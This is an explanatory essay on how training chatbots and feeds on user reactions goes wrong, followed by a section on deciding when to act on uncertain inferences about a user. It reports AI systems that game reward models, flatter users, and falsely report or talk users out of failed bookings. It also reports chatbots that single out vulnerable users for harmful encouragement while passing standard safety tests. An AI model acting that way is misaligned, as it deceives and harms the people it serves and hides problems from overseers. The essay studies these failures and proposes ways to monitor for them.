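A trait can spread even if it lowers the average score. Suppose 90% of comic songs aren't funny and score −1, while 10% are hilarious and score 4. All other songs score 0. Comic songs then average −0.5. Weak training, with β at 0.1, makes them slightly rarer. Strong training, with β at 1, multiplies their odds by nearly 6 because it favours the few highest scores. A safe result in a trial with weak training therefore may not predict what strong training will do.

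Another common method generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If a trait appears in 1% of outputs, keeping the best of four can raise its frequency to at most 3.9%, but the increases compound if developers train the model on the selected outputs and repeat the process. Neither method can select a trait that the original model never produces.

### Facebook's five-point reactions

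Facebook gave users five emoji reactions besides the "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, the formula that ranked posts in the news feed counted each of these reactions as five likes, according to internal documents described in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The company reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step, so the post must have made a stronger emotional impression.

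That reasoning relied on the intensity of a reaction and ignored its valence. A post with 30 angry reactions earned 150 points, while a post with 100 likes earned 100. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, encouraged a user to click "angry" to signal dislike, although this would make Facebook show similar posts more often. The formula also affected what people posted, because publishers and politicians seeking a large audience could see which posts did well.

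A Facebook employee raised the risk early, asking in a message reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021) whether the weighting of reactions would give the feed a higher ratio of controversial to agreeable content. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. A proposal to lower the weights circulated that July, but Facebook dropped it at the last minute because it was reluctant to treat some emotions differently from others. The table shows how many likes each reaction was worth.

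| Date | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline implied Facebook had singled out anger for promotion, when all five reactions had the same weight. The objection is right about the company's intentions, and the figures also support it. A 2020 document counted 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, angry reactions would have added about 2 billion points and love reactions 55 billion. The article also says that only the angry reaction was reduced to four points in 2018, which conflicts with the Post's account.

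Weighting all reactions equally was a mistake, because a formula can promote anger even if nobody intends to favour it. Anger was a small part of the total but a large part of the score of certain posts, and those posts were more likely to be false or toxic.

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. Merrill and Oremus give no sizes for these effects, and Facebook adjusted other signals at the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain all of the improvement. The unchanged activity still suggests that the company had gained nothing by promoting posts that drew angry reactions.

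### A chatbot trained to earn hearts

Meta's researchers later trained a chatbot directly on an emotional reaction, the heart emoji. Han and colleagues used the roughly 0.1% of messages that received a heart to build a model that predicts hearts, and made that model part of the chatbot's reward. They chose hearts over other signals partly because people who gave more of them tended to keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

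Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried each version. But none of those versions had been trained on the reward, so the correlation could not show what would happen once one was.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on the heart reward and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

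| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The aggressive version said goodbye when users weren't leaving, and it answered a run of gibberish with repeated farewells. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. A goodbye at the end of a pleasant chat probably gets a heart because the chat was pleasant, but the reward model had learned to reward the goodbye itself.

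The goodbyes were the easiest symptom to count, but they explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If each one doubles the chance of a heart, an extra 2.1% of replies containing "bye" would raise the rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have another source, most likely tone, since replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some users may well have preferred the warmer chatbot.

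The reward model still predicted hearts. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, close to the real increases. (Training on oversampled hearts inflates the scores but barely affects percentage changes between scores this low.) The failure was in choosing hearts as the target. Han and colleagues found that the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

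Two of the numbers are treated with too little caution. The 95% interval for the 9.7% gain is about 1% to 19%, but the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. The true interval is therefore wider and may include zero. The link between hearts and continued use is also too weak to justify much. A 28% rise takes hearts from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, this rise would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, based on the relationship the researchers measured.

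Han and colleagues consider the moderate version a healthy balance, because its heart score rose strongly while its helpfulness score fell only slightly. That seems generous, since this version nearly tripled the use of "bye" and halved the follow-up questions. Comparing the words in training messages with and without hearts would have revealed warning signs before training began.

### Four biases and a failed update

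Another Meta team reached a more sceptical conclusion. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. They also trained models to predict what users would do, such as give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and found four biases that made these models unsuitable as a direct training target:

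- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can score well by recognising the use.
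- The model relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest reply.

The last two biases depend on the conversation, not on the reply. If training compares several replies to the same message, these biases should add roughly the same amount to every score and largely cancel out. The first two depend on the reply, so training can exploit them.

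All four can make a reward model look better than it is when the test compares reactions across different conversations. The heart model had an AUC of 0.85 on such a test, and some of that may come from recognising affectionate conversations. Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on separate reactions could rank two replies to the same message, and found it only 3% less accurate than a model trained on pairs. But they used annotators' choices and kept one reply at random from each pair, so the conversation itself gave no clue to the label, whereas it does with real hearts.

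Version 12 of the character model shows how a reward can mislead. The team measured how often a reward model scored a new version's replies above the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations from users but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. When Meta tested it on real users for a week, the number of people engaging hardly changed (+0.05%), and engagement depth, the average amount of engagement among those who used it, fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised depth by 18.2%.

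Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates, or any win rate above 65%, as a sign that the model has exploited errors in the reward. The gap is a reasonable warning, but the 65% limit has weaker support. It rests mostly on one failed release, and the team also changed its annotation guidelines and data before the next versions succeeded. A win rate of 70% could instead mean that a version is much better.

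Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 was one of the most successful, so emoji alone can't explain the failure, but the jump was a visible sign that something in training had changed. Correcting the reward is not always enough to reverse such a change. When the researchers removed all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that it could not reward them, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation and that training had amplified the habit.

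The team kept two user signals, the probability that the user continues and the probability of a thumbs-up. It uses them only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for a training set, where they can do less harm.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

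The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if the main reward itself doesn't change. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.1, the honest reply wins by 0.22. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.02.

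Unlike a facial expression, a thumbs-up is explicit feedback, so a user who clicks it probably did like the reply at that moment. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The data recorded whether users liked a reply at the time, but not whether they were still glad of it a week later.

Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions. This was close to circular, because OpenAI was judging the update partly by the same kind of reaction that the update had learned to produce. The company has since said that it will block releases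 over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. No published experiment removes only the ratings reward and keeps the rest of the update.

### When pleasing the user competes with helping

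Controlled experiments can separate such causes, at least with simulated users. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that finds places and makes bookings. A simulated user responded to each reply with a message and an emotion. The assistant earned +1 for a positive emotion, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. A second reward measured whether the user got what they had asked for. Training favoured replies that scored higher than alternatives at the same point in the conversation.

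The table shows results for two small language models. All the versions had already learned to recognise emotions from examples. "Errors" are details that the assistant made up, or should have mentioned but didn't.

| Model and reward | Task success | Average sentiment | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no reward training | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Llama, sentiment only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
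| Llama, success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Llama, both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |
| Phi, no reward training | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Phi, sentiment only | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| Phi, success only | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
| Phi, both | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

With Llama, the sentiment reward made simulated users happier but the assistant less useful. Each result comes from 3,000 conversations, so chance in the evaluation is unlikely to explain a drop of nearly 6 percentage points. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply can please users even when its information is incomplete or invented, presumably because they can't yet tell.

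Task success rose with Phi, so a sentiment reward doesn't always reduce it, but errors increased with both models. The combined reward gave the highest success rate with each model, which suggests that a user's emotion can be useful information when a direct measure of the task constrains the assistant. The composing app has no equivalent of a completed booking. The closest measure would be asking listeners later whether they want to keep a song.

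### When only a few users reward harmful replies

An average can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users in four settings, including personal advice and travel booking. Some of these users approved of replies that were bad for them. The chatbots started with ordinary safety training, but learned to give those replies within a few rounds.

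In the personal-advice setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves and gave them harmful encouragement, while still treating almost everyone else properly.

A chatbot can learn to give harmful replies even if only 2% of users are vulnerable, because it can treat users differently. Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, and a good reply earns the reverse. Harmful replies for everyone would average −0.96, and good replies for everyone would average +0.96. Harmful replies for the vulnerable 2% and good replies for everyone else would average +1. Training will teach the chatbot to gain this extra 0.04 if the conversation contains any clue to which kind of user is present.

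Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to reveal the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original, because the test questions contained none of the clues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the behaviour but could improve the test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of booking.

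The study's main weakness is that language models played the users. The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful replies and described those users as gullible, though the result held without the description. The study therefore doesn't measure how many real people react this way. It shows that if some do, and the chatbot can identify them, the average rating will not reveal the problem. A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalised and three of whom died. Those cases don't establish that feedback training was the cause, but harm of this kind would disappear in an average over hundreds of millions of users.

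### How much of the blame belongs to people's reactions

Newer evidence suggests that people reward flattery less than the GPT-4o case implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections in which people had chosen between chatbot replies. It measured how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

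A small gap can still do harm once training amplifies it. In the first collection, the more agreeable reply was preferred 59% of the time, ignoring ties. If a Bradley–Terry model attributed that preference entirely to agreeableness, it would give agreeable replies an extra 0.36 points, and training with β at 5 would multiply their odds by about 6. For the third collection, the same rough calculation gives a factor of 1.6. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement are common, and that training shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested.

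How much people favour agreeable replies also depends heavily on who gives the feedback and in what setting. When a user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries to study differences in values, they favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points.

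Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't remove the problem, so a team that discards its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data still has to test for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade replies for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a small chatbot on the grades. Instructions that emphasised these qualities produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones moved behaviour in both directions. The largest increase they measured, 6.97 points across 14 models, required no training and came from placing a profile of the user just before her question.

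*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on how users respond to an answer in their next message. If that message shows no clear emotion, the labelling instructions allow the grader to mark the answer up or down for its quality instead. This avoids counting every neutral message as a dislike, but those labels then record the grader's opinion rather than the user's.

### Monitoring a reward

The easiest check is to count features. Nie and colleagues compare preferred and rejected replies for length, formatting, emoji and stock phrases, then count the same features in the chatbot's output after each stage of training. If a feature is more common among preferred replies, training will probably increase it. With about 1,300 replies from each version, a team would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0%. To detect a 9.7% rise in hearts with the same reliability, it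 would need about 1.7 million prompts per version. The team can therefore find many side effects before it has enough data to measure the benefit.

People can count only the features they have thought of, so they also need to examine samples of the output, especially the highest-scoring ones. The kitchen team could listen to the 50 songs with the highest predicted smile scores. If 40 of them have comic lyrics, the team has found a pattern that average scores would not show.

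A second reward model can catch errors nobody has listed, provided it learned from different data. Nie and colleagues also compare two reward models with different designs, but models trained on the same choices can make the same mistake. For the composing app, one model could learn from smiles and the other from listeners' ratings. If training raises the first model's score and lowers the second's, the team should stop and find out why.

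The next safeguard is to limit the reward. Han and colleagues could see the downside of the heart reward because they trained versions with several weights. They also suggest, but haven't tested, counting hearts only when a reply is helpful enough. In a weighted sum, a high enough score for hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness, which a minimum helpfulness requirement would prevent. Facebook had a version of this problem. It halved the scores of posts its systems judged harmful, but the scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion, so half was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

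Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise limit, a penalty just large enough to stop a known trait from becoming more common. In the first comic-lyrics example, subtracting 1 point from every comic song would keep their share at 1%. The team would need to detect the trait reliably and be sure that listeners don't want more of it.

Finally, the team needs to measure at least one outcome that the system was not rewarded for. For the composing app, this could be whether listeners keep a song after a week, whether they turn the camera off, or what they answer when the app asks. The team should compare these outcomes with those of a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for several months, because a week-long trial can miss slow effects. It should also look separately at the people who react most strongly and those who do worst, not just at the average. More engagement is not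 enough by itself, since listeners may spend longer with the app because they like the music, or because it keeps playing them jokes while they are still looking for a song.

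## Deciding whether to act on an inference about one user

Even if the kitchen app's model is right on average, the app still has to act on its inference about the one listener in front of the camera, ignore it, or ask her. The best choice depends on how likely the inference is to be true and how bad a mistake would be.

### The action threshold

Suppose the app is considering building the rest of the evening's music around one song. Let p be the probability that the listener likes the song, B the benefit if she does, and C the cost if she doesn't, both compared with leaving the playlist alone. The expected gain from acting is

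p × B − (1 − p) × C

which is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

If an evening of the wrong music does four times as much harm as an evening of the right music does good, B is 1, C is 4 and the threshold is 80%. One smile gives a probability of 27%, so acting on it would lose 2.65 on average. Five smiles give 65% if the app wrongly treats them as independent, and acting would still lose 0.75 on average. Starting from 20%, the app would need seven independent smiles to pass the threshold.

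The same inference can justify one action and not another. The costs in this table are invented.

| Action | Benefit if right | Cost if wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play one similar song, which she can skip | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Build the evening's playlist around the song | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Announce the song to her friends as a favourite | 1 | 50 | 98% |

A single smile justifies only the first action, and the team can conclude this without precise estimates of harm. If the inference has a 27% chance of being right, acting on it is worthwhile only when the harm from a mistake is less than about 0.37 times the benefit of being right. Few lasting changes to a profile meet that condition.

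### The value of asking

The app could also show a short question, such as "More like this?", and build the playlist only if she says yes. If the question annoys her by an amount q and she answers correctly, the expected gain is p × B − q, compared with 0 for doing nothing. When q is 0.1, asking has a higher expected gain than acting in every row below.

| Evidence | Probability | Act now | Ask first |
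|---|---|---|---|
| One smile | 27% | −2.65 | +0.17 |
| Five smiles, treated as independent | 65% | −0.75 | +0.55 |
| Seven independent smiles | 81% | +0.05 | +0.71 |

In general, asking is better than doing nothing when p is above q/B, and better than acting when p is below 1 − q/C. Here those limits are 10% and 97.5%. The upper limit is a form of a rule that *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits to Chow, who showed in 1970 that a classifier allowed to abstain should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold set by the penalty for abstaining.

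The advantage shrinks if her answers are unreliable. If 5% of answers are wrong, asking after one smile gains only 0.01. If 10% are wrong, a "yes" raises the probability from 27% to only 77%, so the app still shouldn't build the playlist, and the question has wasted her time. Questions also become more annoying with repetition. The app should therefore ask clearly and rarely, when the answer would change what it does.

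Choosing a good question takes some skill. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four small language models could uncover simulated users' hidden preferences through conversation. The models succeeded in 32% to 98% of cases, depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question, while Qwen2.5-7B first asked about Indian regions, local dishes and festivals, and got to dietary restrictions only in its fifth. The simulated users answered truthfully for as long as the models kept asking, but a real person might stop answering after one or two questions.

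### Calibration for different groups of users

The threshold works only if the model's probabilities are accurate for the person concerned. Suppose the app gives an 80% probability for two groups of equal size, but the true figure is 95% for expressive listeners and 65% for reserved ones. The model looks calibrated overall, but acting gains 0.75 on average for each expressive listener and loses 0.75 for each reserved one.

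A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. In *Faces or Models?*, three models trained on the RAF-DB photographs had errors of 0.10 to 0.20 on young faces and 0.18 to 0.33 on older ones. Two models trained on AffectNet stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 at every age. Yet the AffectNet models are the ones that often mistake an older person's resting face for an emotional one. Good overall calibration for an age group can hide these mistakes, so the team should also check calibration separately for each answer the model gives.

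Errors in classifying emotion from text also differ between groups. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) found that errors in judging valence were significantly higher for posts by men than for posts by women in all 18 combinations of model and sentiment, and in 43 of 45 combinations of model and emotion.

When a model's only problem is overconfidence, a small correction may be enough. In *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026), Lin, Yang and Chen trained a system to recognise four emotions from speech and text, and tested it on speakers absent from training. Its calibration error was about 0.20. They then divided its raw scores by a constant, called a temperature, which they chose using a separate recording session. This reduced the error to about 0.02 without changing any of the system's answers. The average temperature was 2.7. In a yes-or-no model, dividing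 by 2.7 turns a stated 95% into about 75%, which would move an inference from well above the kitchen app's threshold to below it.

A single temperature for everybody can't correct a model that is overconfident about one group and underconfident about another. *Faces or Models?* tried a more flexible repair, retraining only a network's final layer. A layer trained on 36 older people was 6 to 14 percentage points more accurate on other older people than one trained on 36 young people. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) found that labelled photographs of a few dozen children could similarly repair models trained on adults, but the improvement didn't carry over to other collections of children's photographs. The kitchen team would therefore need labelled examples from its own users, filmed on their phones in their kitchens.

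### Abstaining when confidence is low

A model that abstains gives up some correct answers to avoid wrong ones. Lin and colleagues' system was right on 70.5% of all recordings, and on 74.3% of those left after it dropped the fifth whose predictions were most spread out. Those figures imply that about 55% of the dropped answers were correct. The system's ordinary confidence score identified errors better than this spread did, so a team should compare several measures of uncertainty before choosing one.

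Abstention worked better in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which predicted which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Its model was 72.8% accurate on all 291 clear preferences, 83.7% on the more confident half and 88.8% on the most confident quarter. The accuracy of each separate quarter follows from the published figures:

| Confidence | Accuracy within that quarter |
|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 89% |
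| Second quarter | 79% |
| Third quarter | 61% |
| Lowest quarter | 63% |

If a team with an 80% threshold acts on the whole upper half because its accuracy is 83.7%, it will include the second quarter, which is slightly below the threshold by itself. The first quarter's higher accuracy raises the combined figure above 80%. Even the first quarter may only just pass, because with only about 73 comparisons in each quarter, its 89% accuracy has a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 94%.

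The team also needs to recheck calibration on the predictions it keeps. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* cites work by Fisch and colleagues showing that a model can be poorly calibrated on the cases where it does not abstain.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. To use it, the kitchen team would:

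1. Collect plays that the model has not trained on and ask listeners whether they liked each song.
2. Give each play a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the listener's actual answer, so a high score means a surprising answer.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.
4. For each new play, include every answer whose score would be no higher than that.

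With 99 plays and α at 10%, the team takes the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every answer the model considers at least 15% probable. After a faint smile, the model gives "like" 27% and "dislike" 73%, so the set includes both and the app has no basis for acting on the smile.

The method guarantees that at least 90% of sets will contain the true answer, provided the calibration plays and new plays are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, as when both are random draws from the same source. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be larger.

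The app can also meet the 90% guarantee and still be right less than 90% of the time when it acts. Suppose that out of 100 plays, 80 produce a set with both answers and 20 produce a set containing only "like". If 10 of those 20 are wrong, 90 of the 100 sets contain the truth, as guaranteed. But the app acts only on the 20 single answers, so half of its actions are mistakes.

Yu, Long and Tang (2025), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets*, applied the method to five small networks that were 32% to 43% accurate at recognising six emotions in acted speech. With the error rate set at 10%, the sets contained the right emotion as often as guaranteed, but they included about 4 to 4.6 of the six emotions on average. Sets that large accurately reflect how weak the evidence is, but they are of little use in a product meant to identify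 how somebody feels.

When Yu and colleagues calibrated on one collection of recordings and tested on another, the standard method fell short of its target coverage. They propose a version that recalibrates on small batches, and report that it keeps its coverage. At low error rates, it does so because its set always contains every emotion and so can't be wrong. The version drops an emotion only if a statistic reaches 1/α, which is 10 for an error rate of 10%. With five calibration recordings per batch, as in their experiment, the statistic can't exceed 6.

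### What the guarantee means for a new user

A guarantee that holds on average across all plays can fail for particular listeners. If prediction sets contain the right answer 95% of the time for 90% of listeners, they can contain it only 45% of the time for the other 10% and still average 90%. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found this pattern in predictions about Alzheimer's disease, where the sets were too cautious for most patients, which hid that they failed high-risk patients too often.

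The team could calibrate each group separately, but smaller groups give less stable thresholds. Equal coverage may also be unfair in practice, because one group may get short, useful sets while another gets sets that include almost everything. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had language models make decisions using these sets and measured how much each group's accuracy improved. Groups with similar set sizes tended to improve by similar amounts, while equal coverage often made the improvements less equal. Language models may not use the sets as people do, although two methods ranked in the same order as in an earlier experiment with people.

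Liu and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without strong assumptions. A new listener is a hard case because her plays may not resemble anyone else's. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) tested four methods on clinical brain recordings. One personalised method greatly improved coverage when the data were split at random, but its prediction sets seemed too small for new patients. None of the four methods reached its target coverage in every setting.

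The kitchen team can at least hold out whole listeners when it calibrates, so that the guarantee holds on average over new people. To base a guarantee on the listener's own data, the team needs her answers, and at an error rate of 10% the formula in step 3 requires at least nine. With only eight, the formula would call for the ninth-smallest score, which doesn't exist. The answers must also come from plays that resemble her future ones, so answers collected at a party would be a poor basis for quiet evenings.

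### Assistants that guess about their users

Chatbots with memory face the same decision on a larger scale, because a guess stored today can affect replies for months. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces MirageBench, which measures how often such assistants make claims about a user that go beyond the evidence. It has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, and the assistant receives exactly three facts from each profile. Twelve models each performed six tasks for every user, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile or describing the user's apartment.

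Another language model sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four groups. Grounded claims restated a fact, and reasonable claims went one common-sense step further. Stereotypes relied on what is typical of an occupation or other group, and fabrications had no basis. Stereotypes and fabrications counted as over-inference even if they happened to match the hidden profile. A human annotator reviewed a sample of 400 claims and agreed with the model about over-inference on 95% of them.

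Every model over-inferred, at rates from 35% to 49%. The rate was higher for apartments (58%) than for birthday gifts (27%), and higher for users who fit common stereotypes (45%) than for users who defied them (37%).

These rates depend partly on the tasks. A model has to invent details to describe an apartment it knows nothing about, and a person who asks for a description may expect invention. When Sun and colleagues just asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the grader found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. The danger is therefore greatest when an assistant writes something imaginative about a user and then stores it as though she had said it.

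A small pilot suggests that an assistant's memory could fill up with inferences about a user. Over eight rounds of conversation with two invented users, GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user and kept the entry after she described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. But the models were instructed to keep earlier attributes, so the pilot probably overstates how fast an ordinary assistant's memory would fill up.

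Each model also audited its own claims. For nine of the 12 models, the audits were fairly good at picking out the replies with the most over-inference (AUC above 0.75), but they were misleading for comparisons between models. Qwen3-8B flagged only 13% of its claims, the lowest rate of any model, but had the highest rate according to the grader, at 49%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.60, with an interval from −0.90 to 0.06. The inverse relationship is uncertain, but a team shouldn't choose a model because it flags the fewest of its own claims. The team can use a model's audit to decide which of that model's claims to check first.

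MirageBench gives models stated facts rather than emotional cues, so its rates don't apply to guesses from a user's tone or voice. A comparable test could present the same request in a cheerful, flat or irritated voice and count the claims that only the tone could explain. Tone is usually weaker evidence than a stated fact, so those claims would have less support. But a model might also ignore the tone as irrelevant.

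### When a correct memory is the wrong thing to use

An assistant can remember a preference correctly and still apply it badly. It might let a listener's taste for music with a strong rhythm shape its reply when she asks for something to help her sleep. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) use this example in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* to describe how stored preferences intrude on unrelated requests. They tested whether models could tell when a preference should determine the reply, contribute to it, or play no part.

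When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people did so in 86% of cases and the four models in 6% to 38%, although the prompt included a reminder to judge whether the preference applied. GPT-5 did so in 12%. When there were three to eight preferences, all irrelevant, people rejected all of them in 75% of cases and the models in at most 12%. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Four models are too few to establish that, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score on single preferences.

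Their remedy is to consider how a person would have phrased the request:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

A listener who wanted pounding drums would be unlikely to ask for help sleeping, so the first factor is small enough for that intent to outweigh her general taste for rhythm. Feng and colleagues report that this approach fixed nearly 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a commercial assistant.

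People don't always like personalised replies, even when the replies draw on their own memories. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One reply in each pair drew on their personal memories and the other did not.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Preferred with memory | Preferred without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
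| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the results don't measure its value in everyday use, but they suggest that a strong push to personalise can backfire. Automatic graders missed this. Among the clear preferences, people chose the reply with memory 45% of the time, compared with 67% for one language model and 81% for a reward model. A company that tuned its assistant to score well with those graders would probably end up with more personalisation than its users want.

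### How people react to inferences about themselves

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 2026) built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. The participants mostly felt curious, and their average comfort with 215 inferences was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected.

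Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. One participant had pasted a job advertisement into a chat, and the tool treated details from it as facts about that person. It also treated another participant's single request as a habit. Other inferences were correct but unwelcome. Of the 166 inferences that participants rated as accurate, there were 23 that they saw no use in the system knowing. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't want it to remember anything about family or emotions.

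The action threshold applies only if acting on a correct inference has some benefit, B. If the listener doesn't want the app to use her mood at all, B is zero or negative, and no probability is high enough to justify acting.

Users' comfort also depends on who gets the information. It averaged 3.75 for the chatbot's own company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on a user's behalf. These averages probably overstate the general public's comfort, since most participants used chatbots daily and all had agreed to let a research tool process their chats.

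### Keeping a memory that can be wrong

A memory should record the evidence, not just the conclusion. If the kitchen app stores only "likes this song", nobody can later discover that all five smiles came from one evening. A more useful entry would look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Smiled on all five plays, all on the evening of 3 March |
| Status | Guess |
| Probability that she likes the song | 34% |
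| Situation | Cooking; the app doesn't know whether she had company |
| Expires | After one month without new evidence |
| Her correction | None yet |

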